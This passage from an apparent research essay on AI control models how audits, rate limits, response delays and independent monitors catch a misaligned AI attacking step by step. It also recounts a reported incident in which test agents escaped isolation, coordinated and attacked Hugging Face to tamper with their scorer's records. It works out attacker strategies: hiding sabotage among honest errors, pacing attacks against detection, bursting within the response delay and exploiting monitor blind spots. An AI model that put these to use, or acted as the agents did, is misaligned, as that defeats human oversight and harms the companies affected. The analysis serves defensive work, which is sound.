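This test fails if honest errors also lean one way. People tend to check a surprising result more carefully than a welcome one, so a research team's innocent mistakes may favour whatever it hoped to find. Reviewers also need to guess which conclusions an attacker might want to promote. Still, the direction of errors seems a better clue than their number whenever the damage depends on pushing people towards one belief.

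### Limiting what the AI can influence

A careful attacker might not need to increase its total number of errors. An AI with an honest error rate of 1% could try harder on unimportant tasks, avoid some of its usual mistakes there, and deliberately make the same number where they do damage, so its total would look normal.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study how much harm an AI can do while agreeing with everything its users can check. In their main example, a risky treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The decision maker gives the AI one more fact about each patient, which splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks the AI how that fact relates to the need for treatment.

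In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this truthfully. The decision maker treats them all and gains 0.4 per patient on average. But a misaligned AI could report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the known total. The decision maker then treats the entire larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient on average.

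The proposed remedy is to limit the share of patients whose treatment the AI can affect. Suppose the decision maker knows that only 25% of patients need treatment, and so treats nobody without advice. If the AI learns only a fact that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause at most that 1% to receive needless treatment. To get the other 99% treated, it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which the known total rules out. If half of all patients need treatment, the limit is weaker, because the AI can make a believable false claim about either group.

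Limiting how many important decisions an AI can affect can prevent a catastrophe even if no audit ever finds anything. If the AI must make 400 attempts to cause a catastrophe but can affect only 300 important decisions, it fails. The same limit means that a well-meaning AI can help with only 300 decisions. In the 25% example, each additional patient within the AI's influence adds as much possible benefit and as much possible harm as the one before, so someone who simply weighs the best case against the worst should trust the AI fully or not at all.

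A catastrophe that needs k successes changes this conclusion. Harm in *Friend or Foe* grows steadily with the number of wrong treatments, but here it jumps at the kth success. A limit just below that point prevents the catastrophe and keeps most of the benefit, so partial trust becomes reasonable, except at k = 1, where the only safe limit is zero. For this to work, the company has to know roughly what k is, and the limit has to cover all copies of the AI whose effects add up.

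### Audits that detect slow damage

The square-root threshold holds only for random samples. If reviewers audit the tasks that look most suspicious, they will probably find more errors per hour, but they can't compare that number with f, because f describes ordinary tasks. Reviewers can do both kinds of audit if they use only the random ones for the pooled test.

They also need to keep old results and combine them. Records held separately by different people have the same weakness as short batches. Suppose 25 customers each give an AI 4,000 tasks and audit 2% of them. By the formula, the AI can hide 134 harmful acts from each customer, or 3,354 in all, while a company that pooled the audits could expect to notice a problem once the total reached about 671. At that point, most of the 25 customers would have found one error or none, and would have no reason to complain.

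A long record is less useful if the AI changes, because a new version may have a different honest error rate, which adds to the uncertainty about f. Reviewers can re-estimate f for each version from comparable work and add up the excess errors across versions. If they restarted the count at every update, a patient attacker would get a new allowance each time.

Avenhaus and colleagues assume that the plant operator's data are genuine, and Lyman notes that the designers of Rokkasho's safeguards credited the system's success above all to full cooperation between the operator, the state and the IAEA. An attacker won't cooperate, so the AI under review shouldn't write or store the audit results. It shouldn't see them either, because an AI that could read the running error count could stop attacking whenever the count was high and start again when it was low. Avenhaus and Zamir include a similar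 choice in one version of their game, where the operator can look at the first balance and abandon the theft if the shortfall is already large.

Defenders also need to be able to investigate a pooled alarm. By 1994, a Japanese nuclear fuel plant had 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator measured the material stuck in its equipment with an instrument that was uncertain by about 15%, or 10 kilograms, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. Inspectors wanted the equipment cut open, but the operator refused until the dispute became public. The clean-up took two more years and cost $100 million. NPPP (2016), a University of Texas research project on nuclear proliferation, reports that experts have discussed better safeguards for decades, but that industry opposition, concerns about national sovereignty and cost have prevented their adoption. To learn whether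 its AI's errors are deliberate, a company will need saved data and the means to rerun old work, and both are cheaper to arrange before an alarm.

Finally, reviewers can reduce the number of honest errors. Since m depends on f/q, cutting f to a quarter halves the number of harmful acts the AI can hide, as does quadrupling the audits. In the deployment of 100,000 tasks, halving that number takes either 6,000 extra audits or a cut in the honest error rate from 1% to 0.25%. Automatic checks that remove honest errors may well be cheaper than the extra audits, and they improve the work even if the AI is harmless.

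If f is low enough, the difference between ambiguous and conclusive evidence almost disappears. Suppose an honest AI makes one mistake in 100,000 tasks. Two errors in 2,000 audits would then happen by chance in about one in 5,000 deployments, so reviewers could investigate as soon as they found the second error. An attacker would have an even chance of triggering an investigation after about 83 acts, compared with about 670 if the honest AI's error rate were 1%.

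## When every step must go undetected

An attack that needs an unbroken chain of undetected steps ends at the first detection, unlike the slow corruption of research. The steps also depend on one another; for example, an AI can't use a password it failed to find. A failed step can therefore stop the attack even if nobody notices it.

### Starting again after a failure

If the AI gets only one try at a chain of k steps, each step has to succeed and escape detection. Using u for s(1 − c), as in the race model,

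P(win) = (s(1 − c))^k = u^k.

With s = 0.9, c = 0.02 and k = 10, u is 0.882 and the attacker wins 28% of the time. Its own failures reduce its chance of winning more than detection does. It would win only 35% of the time if there were no reviewers, but 82% of the time if every step worked and reviewers still caught 2% of steps.

Now suppose that an unnoticed failure sends the attacker back to the first step, where it can try again. Let w = (1 − c)(1 − s) be the chance that a step fails unnoticed. The AI gets through the first i steps of a run with probability u^i, so the chance that a run ends in an unnoticed failure is

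w(1 + u + … + u^(k−1)) = w(1 − u^k)/(1 − u).

After such a failure, the AI's chance of winning is what it was at the start. This gives an equation for P(win), and since u, w and c add up to 1, it simplifies to

P(win) = u^k(1 − u)/(c + wu^k).

In the example, this derivation gives 0.70. If the attacker loses only the step that failed, the ten successes need not be consecutive, so the race formula applies and the chance is 0.80.

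| Steps (k) | One try | Back to the start after a failure | Only the failed step is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.081 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.49 |

Restarts can't multiply the attacker's chance of winning by more than (1 − u)/c, which is 5.9 here, however long the chain is. On a long chain, each further step therefore lowers that chance by about 12%, almost as if the AI had only one try. If the attacker keeps its progress after a failed step, each further step lowers its chance by only about 2%. At k = 32, a company can cut the attacker's chance from 49% to 10%, without catching anyone, by arranging its systems so that a failed step wipes out the earlier ones.

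The protection is weaker against a more reliable AI. If s rises from 0.9 to 0.99, an attacker that has to restart after each failure wins a 32-step chain 48% of the time instead of 10%.

It also depends on the intruder being unable to try again after being caught. The intruder described by Hutchins and colleagues tried three times. If defenders detect 10% of attempts at each of seven stages, an intruder who makes no mistakes has a 48% chance of getting through. If the intruder can try three times, even after being caught, the chance of getting through at least once rises to 86%.

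### The best pace

So far, the AI's speed makes no difference. But a slow attacker gives people more time to find its back doors, and a fast one draws attention by taking unusual actions close together.

Let v be the pace in steps per day. Suppose that haste adds αv to the catch probability of each step, and that people discover a half-finished attack at a rate of h per day. A step takes 1/v days, so if all these risks are small, the total risk per step is about

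c + αv + h/v.

The sum is lowest when the last two terms are equal, which happens at

v = √(h/α).

For example, if α = 0.005 and h = 0.02, the best pace is two steps a day. At that pace, haste and exposure each add 0.01 to the risk per step, for a total of 0.02. The total rises to 0.025 at one or four steps a day, and to 0.0425 at half a step or eight steps a day.

In this derivation, the best pace doesn't depend on the length of the chain, because every step involves the same trade-off. Restarts don't change the best pace either, since a lower risk per step improves the attacker's chances at any k. The result needs a small correction if nobody can find anything until the first step is complete. A chain of k steps then has only k − 1 periods of exposure, so the best pace is 5% slower at k = 10 and 29% slower at k = 2.

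A longer chain makes the AI less willing to begin. Suppose that being caught is half as bad for the AI as winning is good, so that it should start only if its chance of winning exceeds one third. With s = 0.9, c = 0.02 and restarts, that chance is 34% for 20 steps and 31% for 21, so the AI would start the 20-step chain but not the 21-step one. If the company has already given the AI access equivalent to completing the first few steps, the remaining chain may be short enough to be worth starting.

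Before the AI begins its attack, it can wait for a good opening without risking discovery, like an attacker that needs one success. Once it has begun, each day of waiting carries a 2% risk of discovery in the example, so it should wait another day only if that lowers the next step's chance of being caught by more than two percentage points. Auditors should therefore expect a long quiet period followed by a burst of attack steps. Ten steps at two a day take five days, and in a deployment of 10,000 tasks they amount to an attack rate of 0.1%.

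Defenders can't tell from the pace of an attack how well their defence is working. The attacker should go twice as fast if reviewers search for half-finished attacks so thoroughly that h quadruples, but half as fast if they get better at noticing haste and α quadruples. Either change doubles the combined risk from haste and exposure, from 0.02 to 0.04 per step. If steps never fail by themselves and there is no other source of detection, the attacker's chance of completing ten steps undetected falls from 82% to 66% in both cases.

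### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has measured how far AI systems get along such a chain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It also completed AISI's other simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

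If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing six times in ten would require a success rate of 0.6^(1/32), or about 98.4%, per step. Finishing three times in ten would require 96.3%. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore double the completion rate. Because ten attempts are a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for six out of ten is wide, from 26% to 88%, which corresponds to 95.9% to 99.6% per step.

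The steps were probably not equally hard. If every step had a 96.3% chance of success and runs stopped at the first failure, runs would average about 18 completed steps overall, and unfinished runs about 12. In AISI's April test, the overall average was 22, which means the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. This suggests that the harder steps come late in the chain, although seven runs are too few to be sure.

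AISI's network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the AI faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alert. The results therefore measure the AI's ability to complete the steps, with c effectively at zero. The AI could also keep working on a difficult step until its computing budget ran out, so 98.4% is not the success rate of a single act. Under audit, every retry would be another chance to catch the AI.

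Even a low detection rate would greatly reduce the chance of completing all 32 steps. If reviewers caught 2% of steps, a completion rate of 60% would fall to 31%, and if they caught 10%, it would fall to 2%. These figures assume that reviewers have one chance to catch each step and that the AI behaves the same way when observed. A cautious AI might avoid noisy actions and so be slower, less successful and harder to catch. AISI plans simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses, which would provide evidence about c.

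### Is the failure rate constant?

The formula u^k treats each step as equally likely to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested a closely related idea on ordinary work, mostly in software. His data came from METR, a research organisation that rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time.

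Ord proposed that an AI has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Its success rate would then have a half-life, so an AI that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. This pattern would arise if tasks consisted of many small steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task.

The hypothesis predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise.

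A constant failure rate fits the figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) much less well. The paper puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. A constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 50 minutes, but METR's results imply only about 1 hour 10 minutes, or 0.10 times the 50% horizon.

Some of the gap may come from METR's method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the results. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve and push the two horizons apart. When METR treated every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2, which raised the ratio to roughly 0.23. The 50% horizon is also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

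Results for later models don't settle the matter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's frequent attempts to cheat.

There is a better reason to doubt the constant rate than one model's ratio. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which engineers use for machine parts whose risk of failure changes with age. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

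0.5^((t/T)^κ).

The failure rate is constant when κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong and estimated κ at about 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for humans.

| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | Success at a constant failure rate | Success with κ = 0.6 |
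|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% |

With κ = 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 1 hour 50 minutes, much closer to METR's result. If attacks follow the same pattern, a defender who extrapolates u^k from medium-length chains will underestimate an attacker's chance of completing very long ones. For a chain ten times longer than the AI can usually manage, the defender would expect one success in a thousand tries, when the true figure might be one in 16.

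A falling failure rate does not prove that an AI becomes more reliable as it works. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, because the AI soon fails the hard tasks and those it is still working on later are mostly easy. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

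An attacker with an independent 50% chance on each try would succeed within three tries 87.5% of the time. If attacks split into thirds as GPT-5's tasks did, with a 50% chance per try in the mixed third, three tries would succeed only 62.5% of the time, because more tries don't help with a step that the AI can't do. The restart formula therefore probably overestimates how often an attacker succeeds when it keeps meeting the same obstacle.

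Nobody yet has good data on the very high success rates that long chains require. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's and found that each was the better fit for seven models. But according to Ord, the 99% horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds 99% of the time, is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on METR's. A 32-step chain needs a success rate of about 98.4% per step to succeed 60% of the time, and that per-step rate is close to the poorly measured range. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

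Which chain formula applies also depends on how well an AI recovers from mistakes. *Is there a half-life* took the constant rate as a sign that AI agents recovered poorly. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Greater reliability raises s. The ability to repair a failed step without starting over also moves an AI from the restart formula towards the race formula. At k = 20, its chance is 34% under the restart formula and 64% under the race formula.

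METR's tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, but an attack inside a real company might not have such goals. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at work that called for judgement. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmarks suggest. An AI's time horizon may therefore overstate its ability to carry out an attack chain that depends on judging how colleagues will react, though perhaps not one made of well-defined technical steps.

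### Where to put the checks

Since one detection is enough, reviewers don't have to watch the whole chain. They should look for a step that the attacker can't avoid and that honest work rarely involves.

In the deployment of 10,000 tasks with 200 audits, reviewers recognise a harmful step 80% of the time when they audit it. Random audits therefore catch each step with probability 0.016, and an attacker whose ten steps always work unless caught gets through 85% of the time. If every possible chain includes a change to access rights, and only 150 tasks involve such a change, reviewers can audit all 150. This reduces the attacker's chance of success to 20% and leaves 50 audits for other tasks.

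Concentrating audits on one step helps even if no step is rare, because the attacker is more likely to survive many small risks than one large risk equal to their sum. Suppose each of the ten steps belongs to a different type of task, there are 1,000 tasks of each type, and reviewers can do 1,000 audits. If they spread the audits evenly, c is 0.08 at every step and the attacker wins 43% of the time. If they review every task of one type, the attacker wins 20% of the time.

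This only works if the attacker can't avoid the step. A perfectly reliable attacker would rather take up to 99 randomly audited steps, each with c = 0.016, than one step with c = 0.8. An attacker that succeeds at 90% of its steps would still prefer up to 14 of them. So blocking the obvious route may achieve little against a capable AI if a longer one is open. Reviewers should spread their audits evenly when the steps look alike to them, or when the attacker can avoid any single step.

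As in the race model, only the last step needs review before execution. The other steps can be reviewed afterward, as long as those reviews finish before the attacker completes the chain. If the attacker takes two steps a day, reviewers have less than five days between the first and last steps of a ten-step chain.

### Checks that fail together

The formulas for long chains multiply the chances of escaping each check, which is valid only if the checks fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the same conditions defeat all of them, in which case nine of the ten add no protection.

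Dung and Mai discuss methods for making AI systems safe in the first place, but audits of a chain have the same weakness. One automated monitor might review every step, or several monitors might share the same training data and so the same blind spots. Suppose that reviewers catch 10% of harmful steps on average. If the checks are independent, an attacker that makes no mistakes of its own gets through 32 steps undetected 3.4% of the time. Now suppose that the monitor can't detect one kind of attack in ten and catches 11.1% of the steps in the other nine kinds. The average is still 10%, but an attacker that picks one kind at random and uses it for every step gets through 12% of the time. Lengthening the chain to 100 steps would lower that only to about 10%, because the monitor would still miss every step of the undetectable kind.

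An attacker that knows about the blind spot will always choose attacks that fall in it, rather than picking at random. A longer chain then protects the company only because the AI may fail at one of the steps.

A weaker second check can therefore add more protection than a stronger one if it misses attacks for different reasons than the first check does. If the first check on a step misses 10% of attacks, a second that misses the same 10% adds nothing. A second check that misses half of all attacks, but for unrelated reasons, cuts the share that gets through from 10% to 5%. Dung and Mai similarly recommend that researchers often prioritize safeguards with different weaknesses, even if they have higher failure rates. So for a company with one trusted monitor, adding a human reviewer at the unavoidable step may do more good than running a second copy of the monitor at every step.

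## Delay between act and response

In most of the models so far, the first catch stops the attacker immediately. In practice, someone has to run the audit, understand the result, decide what to do and switch the AI off, and the AI may keep working in the meantime. The response delay, L, includes all of that time, much as Christiano's latency includes retraining time.

### When a burst beats the response

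Suppose that every attempt succeeds, that reviewers audit after execution, and that the AI can commit at most R harmful acts a day. At full speed, it commits about RL acts before a response to the very first one can stop it. So if

k ≤ RL,

the AI can finish before anyone responds, even if reviewers catch every single act.

If k is larger than RL, detecting an act helps only if the response arrives before the last act. The final RL acts therefore carry no risk, and the AI wins if the first k − RL escape detection. This short derivation gives

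P(win) = (1 − c)^(k − RL),

so a delay has the same effect as lowering k by RL.

With a delay of two days and at most 100 acts a day, RL is 200. The table uses c = 0.016, as before.

| k | Time needed at full speed | Acts that must escape detection | Chance of winning | Chance of winning if L were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One act | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | Half a day | 0 | 100% | 45% |
| 5,000 | 50 days | 4,800 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

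An AI that needs 50 successes finishes with a day and a half to spare. One that needs 5,000 completes about 260 acts on average before reviewers stop it, with about 62 up to the first catch and 200 more during the delay. It can succeed only by using acts that look like honest mistakes. It would need a deployment of about 5.6 million tasks to hide 5,000 such acts, according to the square-root formula for pooled tests, assuming a 1% honest error rate and audits of 2% of tasks.

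RL has to be well below k to make bursts pointless, because reviewers need many exposed acts to have a good chance of catching one. At c = 0.016, they need about 3/c, or 188, exposed acts for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If RL = 200, an AI that needs 250 successes exposes only 50 acts and still wins 45% of the time.

### The worst pace is in the middle

When each audit is conclusive, going faster never hurts the AI, because more of its acts then fall in the period without risk. Speed can hurt when a single finding looks like an honest mistake. If reviewers raise an alarm only when they find two similar errors close together, then at low rates, doubling the pace roughly quadruples the chance of an alarm on a given day, because it doubles the chance of each finding.

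Let v be the pace in acts per day, and let alarms occur at a rate of γv² per day. The attack takes k/v days, and an alarm during the last L of them comes too late. By the usual formula for random events, then,

P(win) = exp[−γv²(k/v − L)] = exp[−γv(k − vL)],

as long as vL is no larger than k. The product v(k − vL) is zero at v = 0 and at v = k/L, and it is largest halfway between them. In this derivation, the attacker's worst pace is exactly half the pace that would let it finish within the delay.

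The next table shows the result for k = 50, L = 2 days and γ = 0.005.

| Acts per day | Days to finish | Days on which an alarm comes in time | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 98 | 88% |
| 1 | 50 | 48 | 79% |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 37% |
| 12.5 | 4 | 2 | 21% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 37% |
| 25 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

At 12.5 acts a day, the AI attracts attention but is too slow to finish before the response. At 25 a day, it will almost certainly set off an alarm on the first day, but too late to matter. The square law overstates the risk at high speeds, but the worst pace for the AI will still be somewhere in the middle under any alarm rule that makes each act almost riskless at a low enough pace.

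The attacker's best rate can therefore jump. Suppose the deployment lasts 100 days, so the AI must carry out at least 0.5 acts a day. If it can manage at most 24 acts a day, it should go slowly, because the slowest pace gives it an 88% chance of winning and full speed gives it 79%. If it can manage 25, it should go at full speed, which is 50 times faster than the slowest pace.

### How nuclear inspectors handle delay

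An abrupt diversion of nuclear material is a burst of this kind, but inspectors have some extra time because the diverted material must still be made into a bomb. The IAEA's "conversion time" is the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. Its "timeliness goals" are target times for detecting an abrupt diversion. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* compares the two as they stood in 2005.

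| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A response comes in time if L is shorter than the time the thefts take plus the conversion time. By the IAEA's own definition, detection time should roughly match conversion time, but its detection goal for metal is at least three times the conversion time. Inspectors could meet that goal and still discover a theft almost three weeks after the state had finished the weapon parts. The conversion estimate is realistic, according to the paper, since Los Alamos needed nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb.

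The paper also argues that a month is too short for the response. L includes everything that happens after detection, and diplomatic pressure takes longer than a month to work. Even formal reporting from the agency's staff to its board, and from the board to the UN Security Council, would take longer than the conversion time for metal. So faster inspections alone could not have solved the problem for the most dangerous materials. In practice, inspections were less frequent than the goals implied, because the agency lacked resources and member states resisted.

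Interim inspections, held between full inventories, are meant to catch abrupt diversion. If inspectors come on a fixed day each month, a thief who needs ten days can start just after one visit and finish well before the next. If they come at random times, once a month on average, the chance of a visit during any given ten days is 28%. The IAEA's procedures for centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium, therefore included an element of surprise to deter misuse between the routine monthly visits.

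A large enrichment plant could produce weapons material much faster than monthly visits could detect it. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, consider a plant that can fuel about 30 reactors. If its operator converted one of the plant's eight units and had ten days' output of low-enriched uranium in stock, the plant could make 17 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium in a month, or more than one every two days, not counting the time needed for the conversion.

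Goldston and colleagues therefore propose instruments that would monitor the plant continuously and prompt inspectors to follow up. The instruments would need an extremely low false-alarm rate. An operator could also explain unusual readings by claiming a unit was down for maintenance, and inspectors couldn't investigate every such claim in person. The size of a burst also depends on how much enriched uranium is already on site, so shipping it out promptly would limit what a cheating operator could make before anyone responded.

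### Measured delay in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents weren't working towards a catastrophe, but the incident shows how long a response to a burst can take.

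The times below, in UTC, come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to unusual activity in the test, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take a compromised internal system offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First confirmed leak from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 12–13 July | Many of the agents' runs end, and the attack winds down |
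| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Separate activity inside OpenAI's own network sets off an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that links its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

The delay L, from the first confirmed leak to the first stopped runs, was about eight and a half days. The alert of 19 July came only five and a half hours before the end of that period, so nobody at OpenAI had noticed the attack for about 97% of the delay. On 17 July, OpenAI had even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

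The agents needed much less time. On 11 and 12 July, they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access to several of its computing clusters in under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a company blog post that relays Hugging Face's analysis, counts about 17,600 actions over five days, 7,677 of them on 11 July. At that day's pace, the entire operation would have taken 2.3 days. RL was therefore almost four times the total number of actions, so the burst condition held however many of those actions had to succeed.

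Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that the company detected and responded to the attack "earlier this week". But Hugging Face could secure only its own systems, and the agents were running at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) made its first public statement five days after Hugging Face did.

The earlier alerts show that detection doesn't shorten L if nobody acts on it. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the unusual activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

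The figures for L come mostly from OpenAI's own account, because METR's investigation covered only events up to 13 July. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The tests ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, so the delay might have been shorter with those safeguards in place.

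### When agents joined and what could stop them

METR also published a timeline of individual agents, which *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) uses to model their decisions. A mean-field game has so many similar players that each responds to the crowd as a whole instead of to particular opponents.

METR's written account puts the start of the attack at 11 July, but the timeline shows some agents taking part on 9 July. For 32 hours starting that afternoon, about a fifth of the agents using the shared message board were attacking. The share then rose to about 90% within roughly 13 hours, as attackers posted discoveries that made it easier for others to join.

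In the model, every agent on the board already has a correct answer to its task but worries that the scorer will check how it got the answer. By attacking, it might be able to change the record. Let π be the probability that the agent gives to such a check, ψ the rate at which an attacker manages to change its own record, and η the rate at which the agent expects detection to end its run. If agents gain nothing from one another's attacks, an agent attacks only if

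π > η/(ψ + η).

With invented values of ψ = 1 and η = 0.5, the threshold is 1/3. If a discovery raises ψ to 4, the threshold falls to 1/9, so agents with weaker suspicions about the scorer also join. If instead ψ stays at 1 and the agents expect detection four times as often (η = 2), the threshold rises to 2/3.

In one of the best-fitting versions, the agents' beliefs vary widely. About a fifth are almost certain that the scorer will check, and they attack early. Most of the others join when a discovery lowers the threshold below their own π. These agents don't influence one another's decisions, so the sudden rush may have been hundreds of separate reactions to the same news.

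Those reactions could be fast. Of the 163 agents that first read the board after one of the later discoveries, 87% joined the attack, typically within about 18 minutes of arriving.

Detection removed no attackers during the attack, and only 28 of 684 recorded attackers stopped while their runs were still going. Most ran until something else ended them. A fifth of all runs ended in the same 15 minutes on 12 July, which METR thinks was probably caused by an unexpected outside process.

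Graber finds two ways to prevent the attack without making the test useless. The first is a record that agents cannot change, which reduces ψ to zero and leaves attackers with nothing to gain. The second is detection that agents take seriously, such as decoy passwords that no honest task would use and that alert the defenders when used. A more convincing check by the scorer would, on its own, raise π and give agents more reason to tamper with the record.

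Agents that watched others attack for days without consequences would probably come to expect less risk. The model leaves out this kind of learning, but Graber points out that such learning would weaken deterrence. A long response delay may therefore lead more agents to attack, as well as give existing attackers more time.

The paper is a single-author preprint, written with substantial help from language models, and it fits a few parameters to one incident. Nobody measured what the agents believed, and its model takes the discovery times as given instead of predicting them. The paper's timeline of who joined and when is much stronger evidence than its explanation of why they joined.

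### Slowing the attacker or speeding up the response

A company can reduce RL by limiting how fast its AI may act. For reviewers to have a 95% chance of stopping a burst, about 3/c acts must be exposed, so the limit should be

R ≤ (k − 3/c)/L.

If each act has a c = 0.016 chance of being detected and the response takes L = 2 days, the rate limit can be about 156 acts a day when a catastrophe takes 500 successes, but only 31 when it takes 250. When it takes 50, no limit is low enough, because an attacker has a 45% chance of escaping detection even without a delay, so reviewers have to raise c before a limit can work.

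Like a limit on important decisions, this limit has to cover all copies of the AI together, because 700 agents that each act once an hour perform 16,800 acts a day. Limiting all acts would block a lot of useful work, so it makes more sense to limit only the kinds that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as changes to access rights.

Automatic pauses shorten L because the alarm stops the AI before anyone investigates. People can then spend two days finding out what happened without giving an attacker two more days to work. If a false alarm stops the AI for two days every two months, the AI loses about 3% of its working time. That may be acceptable, but staff will be tempted to switch off automatic pauses if they happen much more often.

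OpenAI has moved some way towards this. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. If the flag is serious enough to page the safety, security and research teams, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. In June, staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have to show that continuing was safe.

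If both steps took their full 30 minutes and the monitors flagged an attack immediately, L would be an hour. At the pace of 11 July, the agents would have taken about 320 actions in that time. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It made that judgement in hindsight, about agents that weren't trying to avoid this particular monitor.

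A fast response is less effective if the monitors miss most harmful acts. In the earlier example, an AI that needs 50 successes and can commit 100 acts a day has a 100% chance of winning when L is two days and c is 0.016. Cutting only L, to one hour, lowers that chance to 48%, while raising only c, to 0.1, leaves it at 100%. If the company makes both changes, the chance falls below 1%.

When k is very small, no realistic L is short enough, so reviewers have to check dangerous actions before they are carried out. OpenAI has an automated reviewer that does this for actions that need special permissions. When the company tried it on records of the Hugging Face attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. The result is preliminary, and an AI that expected this reviewer might choose actions that the reviewer was less likely to flag.

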